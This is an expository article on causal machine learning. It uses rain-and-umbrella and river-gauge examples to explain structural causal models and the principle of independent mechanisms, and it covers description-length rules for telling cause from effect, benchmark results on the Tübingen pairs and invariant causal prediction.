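# Short descriptions, interventions and robustness to distribution shift in causal machine learning

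## Causal models, interventions and description length

Causal machine learning studies which variables in a system affect which others, not just which ones vary together. An ordinary predictive model trained on street scenes will link open umbrellas with rain. A causal model also records that rain causes people to open umbrellas, so it correctly predicts that closing them would not stop the rain. Since 2008, a line of research has connected this subject to an older idea from information theory, that the best explanation of some data is the one that permits the shortest description of them. The combined thesis is roughly that if a learning algorithm favours short explanations and is trained on data from a world that people and other forces keep changing, it will come to represent that world as a set of separate causal mechanisms. The thesis also holds that the resulting model will keep working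 when conditions change.

The thesis combines three claims: that preferring short descriptions favours causal structure, that interventions (outside changes to a system) can be used to find this structure, and that models with this structure are robust to distribution shift. Any one of these could be true while the others are false, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Stating them exactly requires terms from causal inference and coding theory.

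### Structural causal models

The standard formal object is the structural causal model. As Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, define it, the model has variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and one assignment for each of them:

$$X_i := f_i(\mathbf{PA}_i, U_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{PA}_i$ (the "parents") are the direct causes of $X_i$, $f_i$ is a deterministic function, and $U_i$ is a noise term for everything the model leaves out. The sign := denotes assignment, as in programming. The right side determines the left, so the expression cannot be rearranged like an equation. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph.

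The definition usually assumes that the graph has no cycles and that the noise terms are independent of one another. The assumption about noise is the more concerning one in most real data, because it rules out any hidden variable that affects two of the observed variables at once.

Because of the noise, a variable's causes fix only a probability distribution over its values, written $P(X_i \mid \mathbf{PA}_i)$. That distribution is the causal mechanism of $X_i$. Under the two assumptions, the joint distribution of all the variables is the product of the mechanisms:

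$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n) = P(X_1 \mid \mathbf{PA}_1) \times P(X_2 \mid \mathbf{PA}_2) \times \cdots \times P(X_n \mid \mathbf{PA}_n)$$

This product is the causal factorization. There are many other ways to factorize the same joint distribution, such as conditioning each variable on all the later ones in an arbitrary list. Such factorizations are entangled, meaning that their factors still multiply to the joint distribution, but a single factor need not match any process in the world.

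An intervention is an outside change to one or more mechanisms. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, typically by fixing its value; a soft one changes how the variable responds to its causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation $do(X = x)$ for forcing $X$ to the value $x$. To work out the consequences, one deletes the factor for $X$ from the causal factorization, substitutes $x$ for $X$ in the remaining factors and leaves them otherwise unchanged.

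Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate the point with two genes whose activity correlates equally well with some trait. One gene causes the trait, so knocking it out lowers the trait. The other only shares a common cause with the trait, so knocking it out leaves the trait unchanged. The two scatter plots look alike, so they are not enough to predict the results of the knockouts.

An environment is a setting, such as one hospital or one country in one year, that yields data from one fixed distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) argue that any such difference in the real world comes from a change in at least one causal mechanism. On that view, a distribution shift is an intervention, though perhaps an unintended one, and a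 theory of interventions is also a theory of distribution shift. The classical guarantees of statistical learning do not cover distribution shift, because they assume that training and test data come from the same distribution.

### Rain and umbrellas

The smallest useful example comes from *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019). Let $A$ be the event that it rains and $B$ the event that umbrellas are open, with $A$ causing $B$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it rains on 30% of days and that umbrellas open on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry days. In a structural causal model of this example, $U$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 each day, and umbrellas open if $U$ is below 0.9 on a rainy day or below 0.1 on a dry day.

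The causal factorization $P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$ thus needs three numbers: 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1. The reverse factorization $P(B)\,P(A \mid B)$ describes the same days, and its numbers follow by arithmetic and Bayes's rule:

$$P(B) = 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$$

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.34} = 0.794 \qquad P(A \mid \text{not } B) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.66} = 0.045$$

Now suppose a wet season raises $P(A)$ to 0.6. Or suppose the weather stays the same, but the town takes over the umbrellas and opens or shuts them each day by coin toss.

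| | Original | Wet season | Umbrellas by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P(A)$ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| $P(B \mid A)$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| $P(B \mid \text{not } A)$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| $P(B)$ | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| $P(A \mid B)$ | 0.794 | 0.931 | 0.3 |
| $P(A \mid \text{not } B)$ | 0.045 | 0.143 | 0.3 |

In the wet season, one number in the causal factorization changes, while all three in the reverse factorization change, even though people respond to rain exactly as before. The old model still works for predicting umbrellas from rain, but predicting rain from umbrellas requires a new one. On days without umbrellas, the old estimate of the probability of rain is now too low by a factor of three.

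The gap widens with the number of possible values. If $A$ and $B$ can each take $N$ values, Bengio and colleagues count the parameters to re-estimate after a change in $P(A)$ as $N-1$ in the causal direction and $N^2-1$ in the reverse direction. For ten values, the counts are 9 and 99.

The coin toss is a hard intervention on $B$, and the probability of rain stays at 0.3. Seeing an open umbrella in the original town raises that probability to 0.794, but putting one up doesn't change it, so $P(A \mid do(B)) = P(A) = 0.3$. The causal factorization now changes in two numbers, both in the single mechanism that was intervened on, while the reverse factorization again changes in all three. With ten values per variable, however, replacing $P(B \mid A)$ means re-estimating 90 numbers instead of 99, which saves little. Bengio and colleagues concede that the advantage is smaller when the change falls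 on the effect's mechanism, so the factor-of-eleven gap for ten values applies to changes in the cause.

### Independent mechanisms, and two meanings of "disentangled"

The example relied on the assumption that a wetter season does not change people's umbrella habits. The principle of independent causal mechanisms generalizes this assumption: changing one mechanism in a system does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about another. Algorithmic information theory can make the second condition precise in terms of whether two mechanisms compress better together than separately.

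Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the principle with altitude and temperature data from weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The joint distributions differ because the two countries have different distributions of altitude. But altitude affects temperature through the same physics in both countries, so $P(\text{temperature} \mid \text{altitude})$ should carry over from one to the other, at least approximately. $P(\text{altitude} \mid \text{temperature})$ depends on how much of each country is mountainous, so it should not carry over.

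The independence is between mechanisms, not variables. Rain and umbrellas are strongly dependent, but the process that makes rain may still have nothing to do with the process that opens umbrellas. The principle is an assumption, not a theorem, and it can fail. A town that grows used to constant drizzle might stop bothering with umbrellas, and then a change in $P(A)$ would also change $P(B \mid A)$. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that the assumption holds most of the time, and they derive from it the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that a small distribution shift usually changes only a few mechanisms.

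Schölkopf and colleagues call the causal factorization "disentangled", but machine learning researchers also use that word for a property of learned representations. The rain example starts with its variables given, whereas a camera records only pixels, and any causal variables behind them, such as the positions of a finger and a cube, are hidden. If the finger pushes the cube off a table, many pixels change at once, but only a couple of the hidden variables do. In this second sense, a disentangled representation is a set of learned coordinates that each match one underlying causal variable, up to order and rescaling.

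A factorization splits up a distribution over known variables, whereas a representation determines what the variables are. It is safer to keep "causal factorization" for the split and "disentangled" for the coordinates. Much of the earlier work on disentangled representations looked for statistically independent coordinates, which amounts to assuming a causal graph with no arrows. Schölkopf and colleagues object that forks and knives tend to appear together, and so are statistically dependent, but one would still want a representation to keep them separate.

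### Why one distribution cannot settle the direction

Suppose a learner has only records from the original town, where nobody has intervened. Out of 100 days, 27 had rain and umbrellas, 3 had rain without umbrellas, 7 had umbrellas without rain, and 63 had neither. The model in which rain causes umbrellas estimates the probability of a rainy umbrella day as 30/100 × 27/30, which is 27/100. The model in which umbrellas cause rain estimates it as 34/100 × 27/34, which is also 27/100. The same cancellation occurs in every other cell and for any counts, as Bengio and colleagues prove. Both models have three free parameters and reach the same maximum likelihood. They then do equally well on new days from the same town, so more data of the same kind will not show which model is correct.

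The situation improves somewhat with three or more variables, because a causal graph then implies conditional independences that one can test. In the chain clouds → rain → umbrellas, clouds carry no further information about umbrellas once we know whether it rained. The reversed chain, umbrellas → rain → clouds, implies the same independence, and so does a graph in which rain causes both clouds and umbrellas. These three graphs form a Markov equivalence class, which is a set of causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences. Independence tests on one distribution therefore cannot tell them apart.

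When two independent causes share an effect, learning about the effect can make them dependent. Rain and a garden sprinkler may be independent, but someone who learns that the lawn is wet and that it did not rain will suspect the sprinkler. Two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same connections, ignoring direction, and the same places where two unconnected causes share an effect. Conditional independence involves at least three variables, so it cannot reveal the direction of causation between two variables on their own.

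Even identifying the equivalence class requires an extra assumption, faithfulness, under which every independence in the data comes from the graph rather than from coincidence. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give an example that violates it. Let $X$ be a fair coin, and let a second, hidden fair coin determine whether $Y$ copies $X$ or takes the opposite value. Then $X$ and $Y$ are independent in the data, even though $X$ causes $Y$.

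### Code lengths and the two-part code

Interventions are one way to break the tie. The other candidate is to prefer the shorter explanation, which requires a definition of an explanation's length. That definition starts from a correspondence between probabilities and codes. If an outcome $x$ has probability $P(x)$, a suitable code can give it a codeword of about $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits. Conversely, by the Kraft inequality, any code in which no codeword is the beginning of another defines a set of probabilities. Common outcomes get short codewords, so in the original town a dry day without umbrellas, which has probability 0.63, takes 0.67 bits, whereas a rainy day without umbrellas, which has probability 0.03, takes 5.06 bits.

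The two-part code applies this to learning. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, states it as a rule: among the hypotheses $H$ for data $D$, choose the one that minimizes

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis and $L(D \mid H) = -\log_2 P(D \mid H)$ the number needed to write down the data with its help. A hypothesis too simple for the data makes the data part long. One that memorizes every accident makes its own part long. For smooth models with $k$ parameters and $n$ observations, a sensible precision for the parameters brings the cost of the hypothesis to about $\frac{k}{2}\log_2 n$ bits, plus a small constant.

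Recording the 100 days of rain and umbrella data without a model takes 200 bits, two for each day. A model that treats rain and umbrellas as unrelated has two parameters and takes about 181 bits for the data and 7 for the parameters, or 187 in total after rounding. A model with an arrow from rain to umbrellas has three parameters and takes 135 bits for the data and 10 for the parameters, or 145 in total. This total is much shorter despite the extra parameter, so we can detect from description length that the variables depend on each other. Reversing the arrow gives the same 135 and 10 bits, so we can't tell from description length which direction is correct.

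The two directions tie because this code uses the same number of bits for every parameter value. A code that used fewer bits for round numbers would give a shorter description in the causal direction, where the parameters are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1, than in the reverse direction, where they are 17/50, 27/34 and 1/22. That difference is an artefact of the numbers invented for this example. It is much harder to determine whether real mechanisms have shorter descriptions in the causal direction.

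### Kolmogorov complexity and the brevity prior

The number of bits needed to state a hypothesis depends on the language used, and the most general language is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ and halts. Grünwald compares strings of 10,000 bits. A one-line program can output a string that repeats 0001, but the shortest program for a record of 10,000 fair coin tosses is almost certainly one that quotes the whole string. The conditional version $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when given $y$ as input.

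Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes $K$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$. On small data sets, however, this constant can be large enough to change the result. A more serious problem is that no program can compute $K$ for every input. Practical methods therefore use restricted codes, like the one for the rain records, which miss some regularities.

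Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, derive the two-part code from Bayes's rule. The negative logarithm of the probability of a hypothesis given the data is

$$-\log_2 P(H \mid D) = -\log_2 P(D \mid H) - \log_2 P(H) + \log_2 P(D)$$

The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so the most probable hypothesis is the one with the smallest sum of the other two, and these are the two parts of the code. It follows that a code for hypotheses is a prior, meaning a set of probabilities held before any data arrive. If the code is the shortest program, the prior is

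$$P(H) \propto 2^{-K(H)}$$

*A Short Introduction to Model Selection, Kolmogorov Complexity and Minimum Description Length* (2010) credits the proposal to Ray Solomonoff, who worked on it in the 1960s. Under this proposal, each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its prior probability. A hypothesis ten bits longer than its rival is therefore 1,024 times less probable at first, and the two become equally probable if the longer one encodes the data in ten fewer bits.

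This prior gives every computable hypothesis a nonzero probability. If the data come from a process $\mu$, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that the resulting predictions deviate from the true ones by at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, so the bound is smaller for simpler processes. The bound applies to predictions that average over all hypotheses, weighted by their probability. Choosing the single best hypothesis is a different procedure. Vitányi and Li show the difference with a coin whose chance of heads is 1/3 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 with probability 1/3. The single best hypothesis puts the chance of heads at 1/3, while the best prediction is the weighted average, 4/9.

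It is unsettled how far this carries over to neural networks. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) points out that for a two-part code over a network's weights, the shortest code length depends on a prior that may be arbitrary, and that this prior in effect determines what the training objective favours.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, avoid writing down the weights. They encode the training labels block by block, each block with a network trained on the blocks before it, and count how many more bits this takes than encoding the same labels with the final network. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small labelled images, this excess correlated with the gap between training and test performance at 0.9 or higher. This is decent evidence that compression and generalization are linked in networks when the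 test images come from the same source as the training images, but linking compression to causal direction, or to performance after a shift, requires a separate argument.

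## Choosing the causal direction by the shortest description, from 2008

A code that uses the same number of bits for every parameter value cannot show whether rain causes umbrellas or umbrellas cause rain. In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) proposed that Kolmogorov complexity can distinguish the two directions, provided that the mechanisms in a system are unrelated. Their theory starts with single objects and no probabilities, and it needs an additional postulate to infer the causal direction between two random variables.

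### Information that two objects share

If two essays contain the same long and peculiar passage, we conclude that one author copied from the other or that both copied from a third. This takes no sample of essays, only the two texts. Janzing and Schölkopf measure the overlap by algorithmic mutual information:

$$I(x:y) = K(y) - K(y \mid x^*)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are objects written as binary strings, and $x^*$ is the shortest program that outputs $x$. Their algorithmic mutual information is the number of bits that $x^*$ saves when we describe $y$. It equals $K(x) + K(y) - K(x,y)$ up to a constant, so swapping $x$ and $y$ changes it by at most a constant. For example, two files that need 1,000 bits each on their own but only 1,500 bits together share 500 bits.

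A match between two objects is evidence of a common history only if the matching part is complex. Janzing and Schölkopf imagine two people who each write down the same 1,000 binary digits. The match suggests collusion, unless the digits are the start of π. A very short program outputs those digits, so the two strings share almost no information, and the match could easily be a coincidence.

### The algorithmic Markov condition

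In a statistical causal model, once we know a variable's direct causes, the variables that it does not affect tell us nothing more about it. The algorithmic Markov condition is the same idea with compression in place of probability. Given the shortest description of an object's direct causes, the objects that it does not affect do not help to compress it any further. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that this is equivalent to a statement about total complexity:

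$$K(x_1, \dots, x_n) \stackrel{+}{=} \sum_{j=1}^{n} K(x_j \mid pa_j^*)$$

where $pa_j^*$ is the shortest program for the direct causes of $x_j$, and the plus sign means "up to a constant that does not depend on the strings". In other words, the shortest description of the whole system is a list of instructions for making each part from its causes.

The equivalence is a theorem, but Janzing and Schölkopf derive the condition itself from a model of causality that they postulate. In this model, a short program computes each object from its causes and some extra input, and the extra inputs share no information. This assumption seems fairly mild, since it amounts to saying that a computer could simulate the process and that the noise is independent.

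The condition is also too weak to orient an arrow between two objects. If $x$ causes $y$, the sum is $K(x) + K(y \mid x^*)$. If $y$ causes $x$, it is $K(y) + K(x \mid y^*)$. By the symmetry of information, both equal $K(x,y)$ up to a constant, so even a perfect compressor applied to the data alone would not reveal which variable is the cause. Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, point out that the algorithmic condition therefore identifies only a Markov equivalence class, just as independence tests do.

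### The rule of least total complexity

The additional postulate is about mechanisms, not data. Janzing and Schölkopf picture a source that emits values of the cause according to $P(X)$ and a machine that turns each one into a value of the effect according to $P(Y \mid X)$. If the designs of the source and the machine had information in common, there would have to be some reason for it, such as a shared designer. Without such a link, the shortest description of the joint distribution is a description of the source followed by a description of the machine:

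$$K(P(X,Y)) \stackrel{+}{=} K(P(X)) + K(P(Y \mid X))$$

The complexity of a distribution is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities to any requested precision. Janzing and Schölkopf credit Lemeire and Dirkx with the postulate used to choose the causal direction by the shortest description. It is a quantitative form of the principle of independent causal mechanisms and does not follow from information theory.

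What follows from the postulate is provable in a few lines. $P(Y)$ and $P(X \mid Y)$ also determine the joint distribution, so their combined description cannot be shorter than $K(P(X,Y))$, except by a constant. The causal pair attains that minimum by assumption, and therefore

$$K(P(\text{cause})) + K(P(\text{effect} \mid \text{cause})) \stackrel{+}{\leq} K(P(\text{effect})) + K(P(\text{cause} \mid \text{effect}))$$

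Budhathoki and Vreeken (2017), in *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity*, credit this theorem to Mooij and colleagues (2010). In practice, the rule is to compute both totals and choose the direction with the smaller one. However, the theorem allows the totals to be equal, so it does not guarantee that the rule will give an answer.

An example from Janzing and Schölkopf shows how description length can differ between the two directions. Let $X$ be a fair coin toss that sets a switch to −1 or +1, and let $Y$ be a measurement that follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu + \lambda X$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. In the causal direction, the coin needs no parameters and the mechanism needs $\mu$, $\lambda$ and $\sigma$. In the reverse direction, $P(Y)$ is a curve with two humps that needs $\mu$, $\lambda$ and $\sigma$, and $P(X \mid Y)$ is an S-shaped curve that needs $\mu$ again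 and the ratio $\lambda/\sigma^2$. If each number takes 20 bits, the causal description takes 60 bits and the reverse description takes 100.

The repeated parameters are evidence against the reverse direction even before we compute the other total. If $Y$ caused $X$, it would be a coincidence that the S-curve sits midway between the two humps with exactly the right steepness. If we moved the curve slightly, the joint distribution would no longer be a mixture of two normal distributions.

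The same thing happens when there are many possible sources and machines. Suppose we pick one of 1,000 distributions for the cause and, independently, one of 1,000 mechanisms. Describing each choice takes about 10 bits, for a total of 20. But $P(\text{effect})$ and $P(\text{cause} \mid \text{effect})$ each usually depend on both choices, so describing each takes about 20 bits, for a total of 40. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that the second total is at most twice the first, up to a constant.

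They also describe cases in which the postulate fails. In a stationary time series, the same mechanism operates at every step, so the mechanisms are identical and therefore completely dependent. The backward description is then longer than the forward one by at most a constant. A hidden common cause can also make the postulate fail. In one of their constructions, a model with an arrow in either direction between $X$ and $Y$ takes $2n$ bits, while a model with a third variable that causes both takes $n$. When no graph over the observed variables attains the minimum, they recommend rejecting all such graphs.

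### A computable score for discrete pairs

To apply the rule to data, one needs a computable replacement for $K$. Budhathoki and Vreeken use stochastic complexity, which is the code length under a particular universal code for a class of models. For $n$ observations of a variable with $m$ possible values, where value $j$ occurs $h_j$ times, it is

$$S = \underbrace{n \log_2 n - \sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j \log_2 h_j}_{\text{fit}} + \underbrace{\log_2 R(m,n)}_{\text{normalizing term}}$$

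The fit is the code length under the best-fitting probabilities. $R(m,n)$ is the sum, over every possible data set of that size, of the highest probability that any model in the class gives to it. This code avoids the somewhat arbitrary decision, needed in a two-part code, about how to write down the parameters. Its length exceeds the fit by the same amount for every data set, and no other code for the class has a smaller worst-case excess.

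The procedure first scores $X$. It then splits the records into groups by the value of $X$, scores $Y$ within each group and adds up the results. It repeats these steps with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged and selects the direction with the smaller total.

We can compute the score for the 100 days of rain and umbrella records. Describing rain takes 88.1 bits for the fit and 3.7 for the normalizing term. Describing umbrellas then takes 14.1 and 2.9 bits on the 30 rainy days, and 32.8 and 3.5 bits on the 70 dry days. The total is 145.15 bits, compared with 145.19 when umbrellas are described first, so the score selects the correct direction by 0.04 bits.

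The score picks the right direction here only because rain divides the days less evenly (30/70) than umbrellas do (34/66). The fit terms add up to the same 135 bits in both directions, so the normalizing terms alone decide the result. For two yes-or-no variables, their total is smaller when the supposed cause divides the days less evenly. If people instead opened umbrellas on half of the rainy days and never on dry ones, umbrellas would divide the days 15/85, and the score would select umbrellas as the cause of rain, by 0.3 bits. More data would not help much. For 10,000 days in the original proportions, the margin is still only about 0.05 bits.

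The fit terms cancel for any number of categories, as long as the model has a free probability for each one. The score then depends only on how many values each variable has and how the records are spread over them. These could still be informative about causation, but they are very different from the complexity of a mechanism.

Budhathoki and Vreeken nevertheless report good results. For synthetic data, they drew causes from seven families of distributions and computed each effect as a function of the cause plus independent noise. With 1,000 pairs per family and 1,000 points per pair, the score matched or beat two rival methods in all but one family. They acknowledge that there is no known way to generate data for which the Kolmogorov inequality is certain to be strict. The experiment therefore tests how well the score identifies which variable was computed from the other with added noise,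 and tests the rule only indirectly.

Budhathoki and Vreeken also tested the score on 95 pairs from the Tübingen collection, a standard benchmark of real variables with a known causal direction. The score was correct on about 67% of them. It was correct on all 21 of the pairs with the largest margins, and on 80% of the pairs in the top 45% by margin. Random guessing would get between 40% and 60% of the 95 pairs right about 95% of the time, so the score does better than chance. But they treated every variable as discrete, even continuous measurements, because they had no discretization that provably preserves the causal direction. Part of the score's accuracy could therefore come from how finely the measurements were rounded.

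### Whether codes for data inherit the theory

The rule compares descriptions of distributions, but a practical code also describes a sample. Janzing and Schölkopf considered adding the description length of the data to each side, but wrote that they could not see how to derive this version from the algorithmic Markov condition. Their doubt is reasonable, because the symmetry of information removes any difference between the directions when we compress only the data.

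Marx and Vreeken supplied a derivation in 2021. They take the total length of a two-part description of each variable,

$$K(P_X) + K(x \mid P_X) + K(P_{Y \mid X}) + K(y \mid x, P_{Y \mid X})$$

and average it over data from the true distribution. The result, up to a constant, is $K(P_X) + K(P_{Y \mid X}) + H(P_{XY})$, where $H$ is the entropy of the joint distribution, meaning the average number of bits needed to encode an observation when its distribution is known. The entropy is the same in both directions, so it drops out of the comparison, and what remains is the original rule.

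The result holds only under fairly strict conditions. The joint distribution must have rational probabilities and finitely many possible values, all of its factors must have finite complexity, and the models considered must include the true distributions. Even then, the result holds only on average, not for every sample. The description of $P(Y \mid X)$ must also not use the observed values of $X$. A code that does use them can save bits in the reverse direction, where the data contain information about the mechanism, and Marx and Vreeken show that the inequality between the directions may then fail.

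The theorem shows that two versions of the rule agree. It does not show that real mechanisms are independent, and it does not cover a restricted code that cannot express the true distribution. The score for discrete pairs can express any distribution over categories, but it penalizes parameters by their number, not their complexity, so it does not reflect the repeated parameters that made the reverse direction longer in the coin-and-switch example.

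### Results from 2025 and 2026 on the same pairs

Newer methods use richer models. In *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression*, Tran, Duong and colleagues (2025) predict the effect from the cause with a neural network. Their method, COMIC, learns a probability distribution over the network's weights. The code length is the average misfit plus a penalty for how far this distribution is from a fixed prior. They prove that the direction is identifiable for their class of models, given enough data and no hidden common cause, and report improvements on most of their benchmarks.

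Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, examined what scores based on description length measure. Such a score is the sum of two differences, one between the description lengths of $X$ alone and $Y$ alone, and the other between those of $Y$ given $X$ and $X$ given $Y$. They tested the first difference by itself on the Tübingen pairs, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a score ranks a random pair with one causal direction above a random pair with the other, so guessing gives 50%.

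| Method | Cost of the variables alone | Full score |
|---|---|---|
| GPI (2010) | 49.0% | 68.1% |
| SLOPE (2017) | 53.7% | 80.5% |
| bQCD (2020) | 54.7% | 71.1% |
| COMIC (2025) | 55.6% | 76.0% |

In all four methods, the part of the score that should measure the complexity of the cause predicts the causal direction only about as well as guessing, because each method assumes a preset shape for the cause's distribution, such as uniform in SLOPE and normal in COMIC. Brogueira and Figueiredo conclude that these methods come close to choosing the direction in which a regression fits better. They propose a replacement for this part of the score, based on the theory of lossy compression, and describe the resulting method as competitive with the best on the same pairs.

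They also expect a good estimate of the cause's complexity to predict the direction on its own, but the theorem doesn't require this, because its inequality applies only to the sum. Even so, given their results, the benchmark supports the claim that effects are often easier to predict compactly from causes than causes are from effects, but offers much less support for the claim that the causal factorization has the shorter description overall. SLOPE, which fits simple curves, does better here than the neural network that came eight years later.

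### Uncomputability, the choice of language, and ties

Because $K$ is uncomputable, a compressor can give only an upper bound on each side of the inequality, and we can't tell from two upper bounds which true value is smaller. Janzing and Schölkopf accept that one can establish neither algorithmic dependence nor algorithmic independence, because there may always be a short program that nobody has found. Complexity with a limit on running time is computable, but it lacks the symmetry of information that much of their theory relies on.

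They answer that Kolmogorov complexity is an idealization meant to suggest practical rules. Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025), in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, defend it similarly. They argue that with added assumptions about distributions, its theorems can reduce to simple formulas, which may be useful even where the assumptions fail. That is a good reason to study the theory, but it does not make any particular score reliable. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) describes the inequality as only a philosophical foundation for such methods, with no guarantee that they return the correct direction.

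The choice of description language is perhaps a deeper problem, because it adds a constant that can be larger than the difference in description length between the two directions. For any pair of variables, one could even design a language with $P(\text{effect})$ and $P(\text{cause} \mid \text{effect})$ built in, so that the wrong direction has the shorter description. Janzing and Schölkopf concede that ignoring constants makes sense for sequences of ever more complex objects, but not for a few fixed ones.

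They argue, however, that causal claims depend on background knowledge anyway. The genomes of two unrelated people share a great deal of information because both people are human. If we supply a code for the human genome as background, any shared information that remains suggests a family relationship. We might likewise treat the description language as a statement of what we already know. The rule is then informative when the mechanisms are complex enough to outweigh reasonable disagreements about the language, and a margin of 0.04 bits is clearly too small for that.

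In practice, researchers choose a model class instead of a description language. Stochastic complexity removes the arbitrary encoding of parameters, but its value still depends on which models the class contains.

Some pairs may have no asymmetry. Suppose $X$ is normally distributed and $Y$ is a linear function of $X$ plus independent normal noise. Either direction then takes five parameters: the mean and variance of the first variable, and the slope, intercept and noise variance of the second. With the same precision for each parameter, the two descriptions are equally long. Marx and Vreeken reply that such cases are special, because the reverse mechanism needs a particular form to be independent of $P(Y)$. The difficulty is more general for binary variables. Janzing and Schölkopf observe that the distribution of such a variable is simple at any sensible precision, and their examples of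 large differences all involve variables with many possible values.

An intervention can settle these cases. Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, make the general point behind the wet-season example, that changing one mechanism alters most non-causal conditional distributions but leaves the other mechanisms alone. In the linear normal pair $Y = X + \text{noise}$, where $X$ and the noise both have variance 1, the slope for predicting $Y$ from $X$ is 1 and the slope for predicting $X$ from $Y$ is 0.5. If an intervention raises the variance of $X$ to 4, the first slope is still 1, but the second becomes 0.8. A model in which $Y$ causes $X$ then has to change both of its mechanisms, so a code for the data from before and after the intervention would have to describe both mechanisms twice.

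Interventions also reveal hidden common causes, as in the two-gene example, whereas most of these scores assume there are none. Comparing environments still relies on the assumption that mechanisms change separately, but it only requires checking which conditional distributions stayed the same, not estimating a Kolmogorov complexity.

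## Predictors that stay valid under interventions, 2012 to 2018

If changing one mechanism does not change the others, then a predictor that copies a mechanism should keep working when other parts of the system change. Between 2012 and 2018, researchers turned this idea into algorithms and theorems. These concern the claims that interventions reveal causal structure and that this structure makes a model robust. They do not involve description length.

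### Predicting effects from causes, and causes from effects

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) consider one cause and one effect with no hidden common cause. Predicting a river's level from rainfall follows the causal direction. Recognizing a handwritten digit goes against it, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image, and the learner must infer that intention from the image. Schölkopf and colleagues call such problems anticausal and point out that they are common in machine learning.

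What survives a shift depends on the direction of prediction and on which part of the system changed:

| | The cause's distribution changes | The mechanism changes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the effect from the cause | The prediction rule stays correct | The rule changes; the cause's distribution does not |
| Predicting the cause from the effect | The rule changes; the mechanism does not | The rule changes; the cause's distribution does not |

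Even where the rule stays correct, a model fitted to limited data may be accurate only for the inputs that were common in training.

In the anticausal direction, the rule is easy to repair because part of it still holds. In the umbrella example, a learner that stores $P(\text{umbrella} \mid \text{rain})$ and $P(\text{rain})$ separately only has to replace $P(\text{rain})$ after the wet season and apply Bayes's rule again. It may not need new weather records. If umbrellas now open on 58% of days and people's habits are the same, the new probability of rain $p$ satisfies $0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.58$, so $p = 0.6$. But the learner has to know that the weather changed and not the habits, which umbrella counts alone can't establish. Schölkopf and colleagues could tell the two cases apart only with further assumptions, for instance about the shape of the noise.

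They also predicted that, if the cause's distribution contains no information about the mechanism, unlabelled inputs should not help a learner predict effects from causes, though they may help it predict causes from effects. They checked this against published results for a regression method that uses unlabelled inputs. The method reduced the error on all seven data sets they judged anticausal (p = 0.0156) and made little difference on the nine they judged causal (p = 0.65). With seven data sets, 0.0156 is the lowest p-value the two-sided test can give. However, they sorted the data sets by their own judgement, and nine causal data sets are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The result also concerns independence within one distribution, so it supports the premise of the robustness argument but not its conclusion.

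### Invariant causal prediction

All of this assumes we already know which variable is the cause. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used invariance to find the causes. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with observing in 1943 that a target's direct causes predict it in the same way in every environment. So if a set of variables predicts the target differently in different environments, it is not the full set of direct causes.

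The method, invariant causal prediction, takes data from several environments, a target $Y$ and some candidate predictors:

1. For every subset $S$ of the predictors, including the empty one, test the hypothesis that the relation between $Y$ and $S$ is the same in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that the test rejects at significance level $\alpha$.
3. Return the variables that belong to every remaining subset.

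For linear models, a fast version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. The user doesn't have to know which mechanisms differ between environments. They must assume, however, that the target's mechanism is the same in every environment and that no hidden variable affects both the target and its predictors.

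Suppose that rainfall $X_1$ raises a river's level $Y$, which in turn moves the reading $X_2$ of a gauge:

$$Y = X_1 + N_Y \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2$$

All quantities are deviations from their averages, and both noise terms have variance 1. Rainfall has variance 1 in region A and 4 in region B.

| Predictors | Region A | Region B | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error 2 | error 5 | No |
| Rainfall | slope 1, error 1 | slope 1, error 1 | Yes |
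| Gauge | slope 0.67, error 0.67 | slope 0.83, error 0.83 | No |
| Rainfall and gauge | slopes 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | slopes 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | Yes |

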